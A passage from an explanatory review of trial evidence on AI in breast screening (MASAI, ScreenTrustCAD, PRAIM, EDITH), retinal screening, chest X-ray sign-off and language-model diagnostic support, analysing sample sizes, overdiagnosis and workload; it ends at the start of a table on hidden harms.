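The same 5-point margin would have been very loose for false alarms. Two human readers wrongly recalled 3.5% of healthy women, so a protocol that wrongly recalled 8% could have been declared non-inferior in a large enough study. Kelly and colleagues also used a 5-point margin, and their model's specificity counted as non-inferior even though it wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women and the first reader 4.8%, a difference of nearly a fifth. A margin is easier to judge as a number of people. In Warren and colleagues' sample, 5 points of sensitivity amount to 0.8 more missed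 cancers per 1,000 women screened, and 5 points of specificity amount to 49 more false alarms.

Tight margins are costly when the disease is rare. Suppose both protocols really catch a share s of cancers. For an 80% chance of passing, a trial that randomises women to one protocol or the other needs about

2 × s(1 − s) × 7.85 / Δ²

women with cancer in each group. The 7.85 comes from the chosen confidence level and chance of passing. If s is 80% and six in every 1,000 women have cancer, the numbers are as follows.

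| Margin | Cancers per group | Women per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 251 | 42,000 |
| 5 points | 1,005 | 167,000 |
| 2.5 points | 4,019 | 670,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of women a trial needs. A trial that counts interval cancers would also have to be large. If these occur in about three per 1,000 women, as in Kelly and colleagues' data, ruling out an increase of one fifth would take about 130,000 women in each group.

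Paired reading needs far fewer women, because only the cancers that one protocol catches and the other misses add to the uncertainty. If these are 10% of all cancers, a 5-point margin requires about 314 cancers, or 52,000 women instead of 335,000. Such a study may still be too small to show whether the protocol is safe for each subgroup of women. Warren and colleagues had 723 cancers altogether, but fewer than 300 in 25 of the 29 subgroups they examined.

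## What have trials in breast cancer screening found?

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half received ordinary double reading. For the other half, a commercial program, Transpara, determined how many radiologists read the images. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol and the cancers it found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, Lancet, January 2026) adds the interval cancers.

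### How MASAI divided the reading

Transpara gave each woman's mammogram a score from 1 to 10, which determined what happened next:

- With a score from 1 to 7, one radiologist read the images.
- With an 8 or 9, one radiologist read them, and the program marked suspicious areas.
- With a 10, two radiologists read them, again with marks.
- The highest-scoring 1% carried an extra label. The trial's instructions told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

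Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the images before switching on the marks. They could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

A radiologist read every image, and the program never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. It removed the second reading for about 92% of women. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. The reduction in hours may be smaller, because a reading may take longer when the radiologist has scores and marks to check.

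Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group, which had 76 more cancers and only seven more false positives. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI tested triage and assistance together, so its results can't show which of them led to the detection of more cancers. The marks may have pointed radiologists to things they had overlooked. The scores may have made them look harder at high-risk images, as the trial's designers intended. The instruction to recall the highest-scoring women may also have contributed. A service that adopts the whole package can reasonably expect similar results, but MASAI doesn't show what would happen if the service left out the marks or removed the one radiologist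 who still reads the low-scoring images.

Radiologists often overruled the program, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women with the extra label despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. Recalling the other 400 women would have raised the number of recalls by more than a third. But whether the radiologists were right depends on how many of those 400 later turned out to have cancer, and in 2025 the team didn't yet have the follow-up data to check.

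The benefit seemed to grow during the trial. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. Subtracting the interim cases from the final totals gives roughly 7.2 and 4.5 per 1,000 for the women screened later. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the program better. That is plausible, but each group had fewer than 100 cancers in the later period, so chance could explain much of the change.

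The trial also involved only 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced, and one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists recall only about 2% of women. The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for. If they learned something from the program and applied it to the control group, the trial would understate the program's effect.

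### 82 interval cancers against 93

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. Over two years of follow-up, there were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). In *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University announced this as a 12% reduction, under a headline about fewer missed cancers.

The difference is 11 women out of more than 100,000. If the two protocols had the same underlying rate of interval cancers, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with the AI protocol to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that the AI protocol reduces them.

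The trial does show non-inferiority, because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. But the protocol passed narrowly, and with 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper limit would have been 21% and it would have failed. The trial was also small for its purpose. With so few interval cancers, an AI protocol exactly as good as the standard one would have had only about a one in four chance of passing. The AI protocol in this trial passed because its group had fewer interval cancers, whether through a real benefit or good luck.

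An 18% increase would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. That is the worst result within the confidence interval, and a true effect close to zero or a modest reduction is much more likely. For a service short of radiologists, this is good evidence that skipping most second readings is safe when the remaining readers use the program.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Of these, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 were larger than two centimetres, compared with 48. The biggest gap was in the more aggressive molecular subtypes, with 43 cancers compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues rightly present these comparisons as descriptive, because they made several and even the biggest gap would arise by chance about one time in nine if the AI made no difference.

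Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. But sensitivity as the trial measured it can rise even if patients don't benefit. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338/(338 + 82) for the AI group and 262/(262 + 93) for the control group. If the program had led radiologists to 76 extra cancers that would never have harmed anyone, and had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%. That rise is more than two thirds of the reported gain.

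### How many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed?

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She then has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy or drugs, for no benefit. Nobody can identify an overdiagnosed cancer under the microscope, and doctors treat nearly all the cancers they find, so researchers have to estimate the number by comparing groups of women.

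Because MASAI assigned women at random, its two groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. If the program had only found cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, a similar drop in interval cancers would have offset the extra cancers found at screening.

| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
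| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| Total after two years | 420 | 355 | +65 |

The AI group ended the two years with 65 more cancer diagnoses than the comparison group. Allowing for chance alone, the plausible range is about 10 to 120. Some of the 65 are cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, others might have surfaced years later, and the rest are overdiagnosed. The totals don't show how many cancers fall into each category, so they are consistent with anything from almost no overdiagnosis to overdiagnosis of most of the extra cancers.

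The types of cancer give some clues. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue, and many such cancers never spread. Hernström and colleagues stress that none of the increase was in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the most common in situ type, and that 12 of the 21 extra cases of DCIS were high-grade. This is reassuring, but the invasive cancers are less so because 33 of the 53 extra ones were grade I, the slowest-growing kind (100 against 67).

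Some findings were also encouraging. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive subtype, compared with six in the control group. Most of the increase in small invasive tumours was in those measuring 11 to 20 millimetres, not in the smallest ones. The British replay by Warren and colleagues supports the idea that models can detect some cancers a screening round early.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the additional cancers suggest "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis" because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because harmless cancers are also small and confined to the breast, as are dangerous ones caught early. The increase in aggressive subtypes is much better evidence of benefit, but it was only about 21 cancers.

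The next round of screening could help show whether the 65 extra cancers were found early or overdiagnosed. If they were found early, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group next time, and the totals should converge. But this comparison works only if radiologists read both groups' next mammograms without the program. If they use it for the control group, it will find harmless cancers there too, and the totals will converge even if all 65 were overdiagnosed. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, so the comparison may become hard to make.

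### What the model decides in other protocols

Other studies gave the model more or less to decide than MASAI did. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, the model acted as an independent reader. In the German study PRAIM, the model only advised radiologists during routine screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, and also calculated what would have happened if the model had cleared women by itself. A Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues used old scans to test a similar idea. Yao and Chae (2026) discuss it in a July commentary, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.

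| Protocol | Type of evidence | Cancers found per 1,000 women, against double reading | Reduction in readings | Women whose images no radiologist reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised trial | 6.4 v 5.0 | 44% | None |
| ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and the program | Paired reading | 4.7 v 4.5 | About half | None |
| ScreenTrustCAD, program alone | Paired reading | 4.4 v 4.5 | All but consensus meetings | Most |
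| PRAIM, two radiologists with advice | Observational | 6.7 v 5.7 | None | None |
| PRAIM, if the program cleared "normal" cases | Recalculation | 6.7 v 5.7 | 57% | 57% |
| Norwegian triage | Replay | 2.7% of screen-detected cancers missed | About 70% | At least 40% |

The evidence is weaker for protocols that let the program decide more. Only a paired study, a recalculation and a replay have evaluated protocols in which no radiologist would look at some of the images, and in all three a person still read every woman's images.

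*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled three studies but advises against using the result because they addressed different questions. The studies were MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read with a program's help and found 13.8% more cancers. The pooled increase in cancers found was 13%, with an interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase.

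### The program as a second reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and a program each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the program's results, and that a high enough score from the program sent a case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers therefore learned the outcomes for many of the women whom only the program flagged, so they could count the cancers that each combination of readers would have caught.

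One radiologist and the program would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists, a ratio of 1.04 (interval 1.00 to 1.09). Recalls would have fallen by 4%. Replacing one of the two radiologists therefore looks safe, with a small gain in cancers found. This fits the British replay, in which the model had only a small advantage after human arbitration.

The program alone did nearly as well as two radiologists, with a ratio of 0.98 and an interval from 0.93 to 1.04. Radiologists at a consensus meeting would still have decided whether to recall the women the program flagged, but nobody would have looked at the other women's mammograms. This result is the best prospective evidence for removing both of the usual readers.

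The study's main weakness, which is usual for paired reading, is that every woman had all three readings, so it couldn't show how a radiologist behaves as the only human reader. If the program read alone, the consensus meeting would also have to decide without an earlier radiologist's opinion. The interval cancers among these women can't be attributed to any one combination of readings, because no group of women was screened with that combination alone.

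### Routine use in Germany

PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with a program called Vara. The viewer tagged the least suspicious images, about 57% of the total, as normal. If the radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, the viewer showed an alert and the location of the suspicious area.

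Eisemann and colleagues put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.7 in the other group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same in both groups. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, changed their minds on 1,077, and eventually recalled 541 of those women. These recalls led to 204 cancer diagnoses, more than one for every three women recalled.

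The weak point of Eisemann and colleagues' study is that radiologists chose which cases to read with the program. Some used the AI viewer to read the images tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a convenient zoom function. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis plan, weighting the data to compare cases with the same pair of radiologists and the same tag.

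The results depend heavily on this adjustment. In the raw data, the detection rates were 6.4 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and the AI group had 16% more recalls. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned the extra recalls into a slight reduction. The adjustment was sensible, since the known bias put more of the women with cancer in the control group. To check for remaining bias, the team repeated the analysis with a sham intervention that should have had no effect. The difference was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a remaining bias of 10%, more than half of the main result, is possible.

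Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM than in MASAI. DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. DCIS therefore makes up about 60% of the extra cancers, compared with less than 30% in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues note that some of these DCIS cases might have become invasive later, and that it will take two to three years of follow-up to see whether interval cancers fall. They still call for "urgent efforts" to put AI into screening guidelines, which MASAI's results justify much better than their own do.

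Denmark has also used AI in routine screening, with larger reported gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and the number of readings fell by a third. But comparing two periods can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between them, such as the equipment or the mix of women screened.

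### Letting the program settle the confident cases

In 2022, Leibig and colleagues tested a confidence rule on old German mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The program decided the clearly normal and the highly suspicious cases and passed the rest to radiologists. According to Eisemann and colleagues, this combination did better than either the program or the radiologists alone. PRAIM used the same two categories, but as advice to radiologists.

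Eisemann and colleagues then asked what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged normal. The AI group had 154,891 of these. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. Clearing the images automatically would have avoided those recalls but missed the 20 cancers, out of 1,679 in the whole group. After adjustment, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls.

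Each of those 20 cancers took about 15,500 readings to find, counting two readings for each woman. Radiologists using the viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on such images, which makes roughly 170 hours per cancer. A service could probably find more cancers by using those hours for something else, such as shortening waits for women with symptoms.

The 20 cancers are a minimum, though, because they include only those that radiologists noticed, and the radiologists using the viewer knew that the program had tagged the images normal. Among women with that tag, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference could be chance, but radiologists in the AI group may also have looked less carefully at images tagged normal. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers among these women, which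 is still a small loss at 2% of the AI group's total. The larger unknown is how many cancers both the program and the radiologists missed, which we will learn only from the follow-up.

In the Norwegian study, Moshina and colleagues ran a commercial program on 30,724 examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a layered image of the breast. They proposed that the program read every scan first and that radiologists read only those it rated high-risk. This would cut human readings by about 70%, and the program would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Double reading requires two human readings per woman. A 70% cut would leave an average of 0.6, so at least four in ten women would have no human reader.

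Missing 2.7% of the known cancers may well be acceptable if the program also finds others that radiologists overlooked. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers combined, so it would probably flag some of these overlooked cancers. But a replay can't show whether radiologists would act on those flags.

Protocols like this matter most where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as in American programmes. MASAI saved work by removing second readings, so Topol, an American cardiologist who writes about medical AI, doubts that the saving would carry over to the United States. He expects that delegating very low-risk scans to the program would achieve it instead. A country with single reading therefore can't get MASAI's reduction in workload without delegating some scans to the program, which MASAI didn't test.

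### What the British trial can settle

In November 2026, Britain began recruiting for a trial about six times the size of MASAI. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the cost of EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) at £10 million and the number of women at nearly 700,000 over three years. The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, in three equal groups:

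- Two people read each mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it, and the program replaces the second reader.
- The program reads it first. One person then reads the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, knowing the program's result. Images with a very high score always go to arbitration.

The second group resembles ScreenTrustCAD and the third resembles MASAI, so EDITH will test both ideas in the same screening programme at the same time. Each centre runs all three protocols, and the trial randomly assigns one to each clinic day. It also assigns each centre one of several approved programs. Each program will have too few centres for a good comparison, so the researchers plan to run all the programs on the same images towards the end of the trial.

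Some mammograms, such as those of women with breast implants, are unsuitable for the programs. Two people will read these, but the analysis will keep the women in their assigned group. This is better than excluding them, which is what the Aberdeen evaluation did.

EDITH should measure the effect on interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI did. If about three in every 1,000 British women have an interval cancer over three years, each group would have around 660 cases, compared with fewer than 100 in MASAI. The margin of error would then be about 11% in either direction, or slightly more because of the clinic-day design, compared with about a third in MASAI. EDITH would almost certainly detect an increase of one fifth. If the 12% reduction in MASAI was real, EDITH would have a somewhat better than even chance of confirming it.

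That answer will take years, because the first analysis will cover only cancers detected and women recalled. The researchers will count one more cancer detected per 1,000 women as clinically meaningful, and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. A protocol could meet both conditions mainly by overdiagnosing, so acting on the first results would be risky. The final analysis will include interval cancers and those found at the next screening, which are needed to estimate overdiagnosis. If recruitment takes three years and follow-up another three, the final results can't be complete before late 2032.

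In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the EDITH trial but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. EDITH won't show whether a program can safely clear women by itself, because a human expert will look at every image in all three groups (University of Warwick, *EDITH Participant Information Sheet*, 2026).

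## What has been found in other kinds of diagnosis?

In the MASAI and EDITH protocols, a person still looks at every mammogram. Programs that read photographs of the retina have cleared patients without a doctor's involvement since 2012 in Scotland and since 2018 in the United States. Reading chest X-rays and diagnosing from a patient's history are harder to hand over to a program.

### Eye screening without a specialist

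In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first diagnostic AI in any medical specialty that American regulators approved to work without a physician, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the program gives one of three results during the visit:

- If it finds no more than mild retinopathy, the patient comes back for the next routine screening.
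- If it finds more than mild retinopathy, the patient goes to an eye specialist, who makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment.
- If it can't read the photographs, staff try again, and if that fails the patient also goes to a specialist.

In the 900-patient trial that led to its approval, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 200 of whom have more than mild retinopathy. At those rates the program catches 174 of them, misses 26 and raises 74 false alarms. Specialists see 248 people instead of 1,000. About one in 29 of the people it clears has the disease, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, so the next screening will often be soon enough to catch it.

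Those figures leave out unreadable photographs. If the program can't read the photographs of 100 of the 1,000 people, and these people are otherwise like the rest, specialists see about 323 people instead of 248. In *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) compared IDx-DR and another program with ophthalmologists, using photographs taken without pupil-widening drops. They note that such programs have been highly sensitive in controlled settings, but that missing or poor images and a failure to adapt the program to local needs cause problems in real screening.

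Newer programs have mostly followed IDx-DR's route to approval. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with more than 1,200 patients, that tested a program called AEYE-DS against experts at a reading centre. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the program. Studies like these measure how well a program reads photographs, but a patient benefits only if a positive result leads to treatment.

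*Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda in which a program screened 827 people with diabetes and flagged 275 for referral. Some of the 275 learned the result immediately, while the others waited for a person to grade their photographs. In the first group, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second.

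A fast program can therefore help more people than a slower but more accurate reader. A perfect human grader whose results came late would get about 40 of every 100 people with serious retinopathy to a specialist. A program with IDx-DR's sensitivity would find only 87 of them but get about 45 to a specialist. The evidence is thin, since the difference in Rwanda was roughly 16 patients and barely significant. A person who could grade the photographs on the spot would presumably have the same advantage.

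Some services still have a doctor do the first reading. In Navarre, Spain, general practitioners grade the retinal photographs and refer suspicious ones to an ophthalmologist. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes a program built to assist those practitioners rather than replace them.

### Signing off normal chest X-rays

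Chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and many show nothing wrong. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol in which a program reads every image and reports the clearly normal ones itself. Radiologists read the rest, and the doctor who ordered the X-ray can ask a radiologist to check any image the program has reported. As with the Scottish eye software, the only error the program can make on its own is to miss an abnormality. British rules currently require a person to sign every report, but a program made by Oxipit has European approval to report normal X-rays autonomously.

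Nash and colleagues cite studies of programs set to sign off normal images and pass the rest to a radiologist. These programs passed on more than 99% of the abnormal images (their sensitivity) and signed off between 28% and 67% of the normal ones (their specificity).

The table shows what this would mean for 10,000 X-rays, half of them abnormal. The three pairs of sensitivity and specificity represent different settings of a single program. They are invented, but close to the range that Nash and colleagues give.

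| Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal images signed off | Abnormal images signed off | Share of all images removed | Misses among the removed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 28% | 1,400 | 5 | 14% | 1 in 281 |
| 99.5% | 50% | 2,500 | 25 | 25% | 1 in 101 |
| 99.0% | 67% | 3,350 | 50 | 34% | 1 in 68 |

Each step down the table saves more readings, but fewer for each extra miss. Moving from the first setting to the second saves another 1,120 readings and adds 20 misses, or 56 readings saved per extra miss. Moving from the second to the third saves only 35 per extra miss. At $10 a reading, the price that Agarwal and colleagues used, that is $350 saved per extra miss. This saving is worthwhile if the typical missed abnormality is an old scar, but far too small if it is an early lung cancer.

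The mix of patients matters as much as the setting. In the middle row, if 8,000 of the 10,000 images are normal, as they might be at a clinic that serves general practitioners, the program removes 40% of the images, and one in 401 of those is abnormal. If only 2,000 are normal, as on a ward full of very ill people, it removes 10%, and one in 26 of those is abnormal. This assumes the same sensitivity in both places, though the ward's abnormalities may be easier to see. A hospital could reasonably let the program sign off X-rays from the clinic but not from the ward.

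Radiologists also disagree on what counts as normal. Nash and colleagues mention a study that counted an image as normal only if it had no chronic changes or anatomical variants, and classed images with minor findings as "unremarkable". A program that can also sign off the unremarkable images will remove many more from radiologists' workload. Two programs with the same reported sensitivity may therefore have been tested on quite different tasks.

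*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a check for missed findings in 25,104 X-rays that radiologists at two hospitals had already reported. Software compared each image with its report and found a discrepancy in 5,289 cases. An outside radiologist selected 47 of these as important, and the hospitals' own radiologists agreed on 35, most of them lung nodules. That is 14 important misses per 10,000 images. The true number is higher because the check could find only what the software had detected.

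Those 14 are not directly comparable with the 25 in the middle row, because the 25 include trivial abnormalities and the 14 come from all images, not just the ones a program would remove. A hospital would want to know how many of the 25 matter to the patient, and how many of those a radiologist would also have missed. It could find out by having radiologists read the images the program would have signed off, before relying on the program.

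Even a correct reading may not be enough to decide the patient's care. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request form can recommend the scan, but a program given only the image can't. Someone else must then be responsible for connecting the result with the symptoms.

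### MAI-DxO and diagnosis from the patient's story

A doctor who starts from symptoms has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes these decisions with a language model that simulates a panel of clinical experts. An orchestrator coordinates the panel, which at each step chooses a question or a test and uses the result to revise its list of possible diagnoses.

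In October 2026 *Science* published a study comparing Microsoft's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that there were more than 300 hard cases and that the physicians could use textbooks and the internet.

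These gaps are very large, and the gap on emergency cases is more informative. A generalist who met one of the journal's puzzles in practice would call a specialist, so a hospital would do better than 36%. Every puzzle also ends in a diagnosis worth publishing, so the puzzles can't be used to measure how often the system would pursue a rare disease in somebody with a common one. People running a screening programme would ask about that false positive rate first.

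The step-by-step format improves on exams that present all the facts at once. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told reporters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." But a simulated case is still based on a record that clinicians wrote. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and somebody has to notice that they look ill.

The study compared the model with physicians but did not divide cases between them, so it doesn't show whether a hybrid protocol would do better than the model alone. That depends on which cases the physicians got right. If they solved only cases that MAI-DxO also solved, no division could beat 83%. If they were right on 36% of the cases it got wrong, a perfect way of choosing between the two answers would reach 89%. No such method exists, and because the model was so much more accurate than the physicians, a router would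 have to be very good at spotting the cases where only the physician is right.

Another comparison used the records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. R&D World reports that OpenAI's 2024 model o1 gave an exact or close diagnosis for 67% of the patients at check-in, more than 10% better than either of two physicians with the same information. Later in the visit, when more information was available, its lead was between 2% and 10%. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* points out that the model and the physicians worked from text alone. The physicians therefore could not use anything they would have seen or heard at the bedside.

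Using a model can affect the cost of diagnosis as well as its accuracy. The Express Tribune reports that MAI-DxO's investigations cost less than the physicians'. By contrast, Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. This is probably because Microsoft designed its system to limit costs, while models not designed to do so recommend more tests. A service would have to measure the costs of the particular system it planned to use.

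### Language models in real clinics

Two studies in African clinics tested language models with real patients. Both concern assistance, since a person made every decision.

The larger study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, is a randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. It ran from April to July 2025 at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. GPT-4o checked the notes of 52 officers as they typed and raised an alert if something looked wrong. Another 51 officers worked without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

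Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Both the unadjusted and adjusted differences could easily be due to chance. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the model and 401 saw one without it.

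So a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Because failures were so rare, most patients would have recovered whatever the officer wrote down, and the trial had little chance of detecting a modest improvement. It could also easily miss the rare case where an alert matters a great deal. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who credits the tool with the discovery of a child's heart defect. One case doesn't show the average benefit, but discovering a heart defect may matter more than avoiding several return visits for a sore throat.

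Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the model. The figure for treatment plans was similar. But the experts were reviewing the officers' notes, and a language model is very good at improving notes, so the higher ratings may not reflect better care.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The workers examined patients and drafted care plans, then revised the plans after feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patients, so the model's advice never affected their treatment. The physician later rated both versions of each plan without knowing which was which.

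The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and said that the feedback helped. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards also preferred the assisted plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the assisted plans were no closer to their own. Laboratory testing also showed little or no improvement. The advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add urinary infection and anaemia tests that came back negative, and they did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions.

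The Nigerian result makes the favourable reviews in Kenya hard to interpret. The studies differ in their staff, their prompts and how they chose the advice to examine, so the Kenyan officers may have made better diagnoses. But reviewers who rely on notes can't tell a better diagnosis from a better description of the same one. Notes also omit anything the health worker didn't ask about. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

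People in both studies were poor at telling good advice from bad, and giving a person the final decision is a weak safeguard if they can't do this. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought them closer to the physician's plan. In Kenya, experts examined 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 20% of the 1,000 fully and ignored 23%, and the experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified.

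The model used in the Kenyan trial cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it saved on antibiotics. That model is now old, and a newer one might well do better. But a newer model would still depend on what the officer asked and typed, unless it also interviewed the patients.

### Where automation has worked

Eye screening has gone furthest towards automation, partly because the programs are accurate and partly because they only have to detect whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy. This lets an evaluator count a program's errors and adjust its threshold. Judging whether a chest X-ray is normal involves checking for dozens of findings. Diagnosis from symptoms has no fixed list of answers, so a service can't set one threshold for it or measure its sensitivity with a few hundred cases.

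A positive result in eye screening also leads to a cheap and safe second test, an examination by a specialist, so it is reasonable to accept 74 false alarms in 1,000 patients. For chest X-rays, the second test is cheaper still because the radiologist would have read the X-ray anyway. In open-ended diagnosis, a wrong suggestion can lead to scans, a biopsy or the wrong drug, and each possible disease needs a different test to rule it out.

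Second tests correct false alarms but not misses, so a service also needs a way to check the patients whom the program clears. When people with diabetes return for new photographs, a specialist can regrade the old ones. For chest X-rays, Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the images that the program has cleared. The sample has to be large. In the middle row of the table, 200 cleared images would contain about two misses. If the program became twice as bad, they would contain about four, but that increase could be due to chance. With 2,000 images, a rise from about 20 misses to 40 would be obvious. In the Kenyan clinics, where only 2% of treatments failed within two weeks, a wrong diagnosis would often leave no evidence.

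Microsoft will next test its system at Beth Israel Deaconess, where it will triage patients in the emergency waiting room. This test is closer to the eye clinic than to the journal's puzzles, because how urgently someone needs to be seen is a much narrower question than what is wrong with them. If a doctor still examines every patient afterwards, the hospital will also learn within hours about many of the patients the system wrongly left waiting.

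## What harms can a gain in average accuracy hide?

A hybrid protocol can reduce total errors and still leave some patients worse off. Overdiagnosis in the screening trials is one example. Other harms fall mainly on one group of patients, develop slowly as doctors change how they work, or appear only when the model fails.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with old images. The main exception is loss of skill, which researchers have measured during routine care.

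| Possible harm | Main evidence | Measured in clinics? |
|---|---|---|
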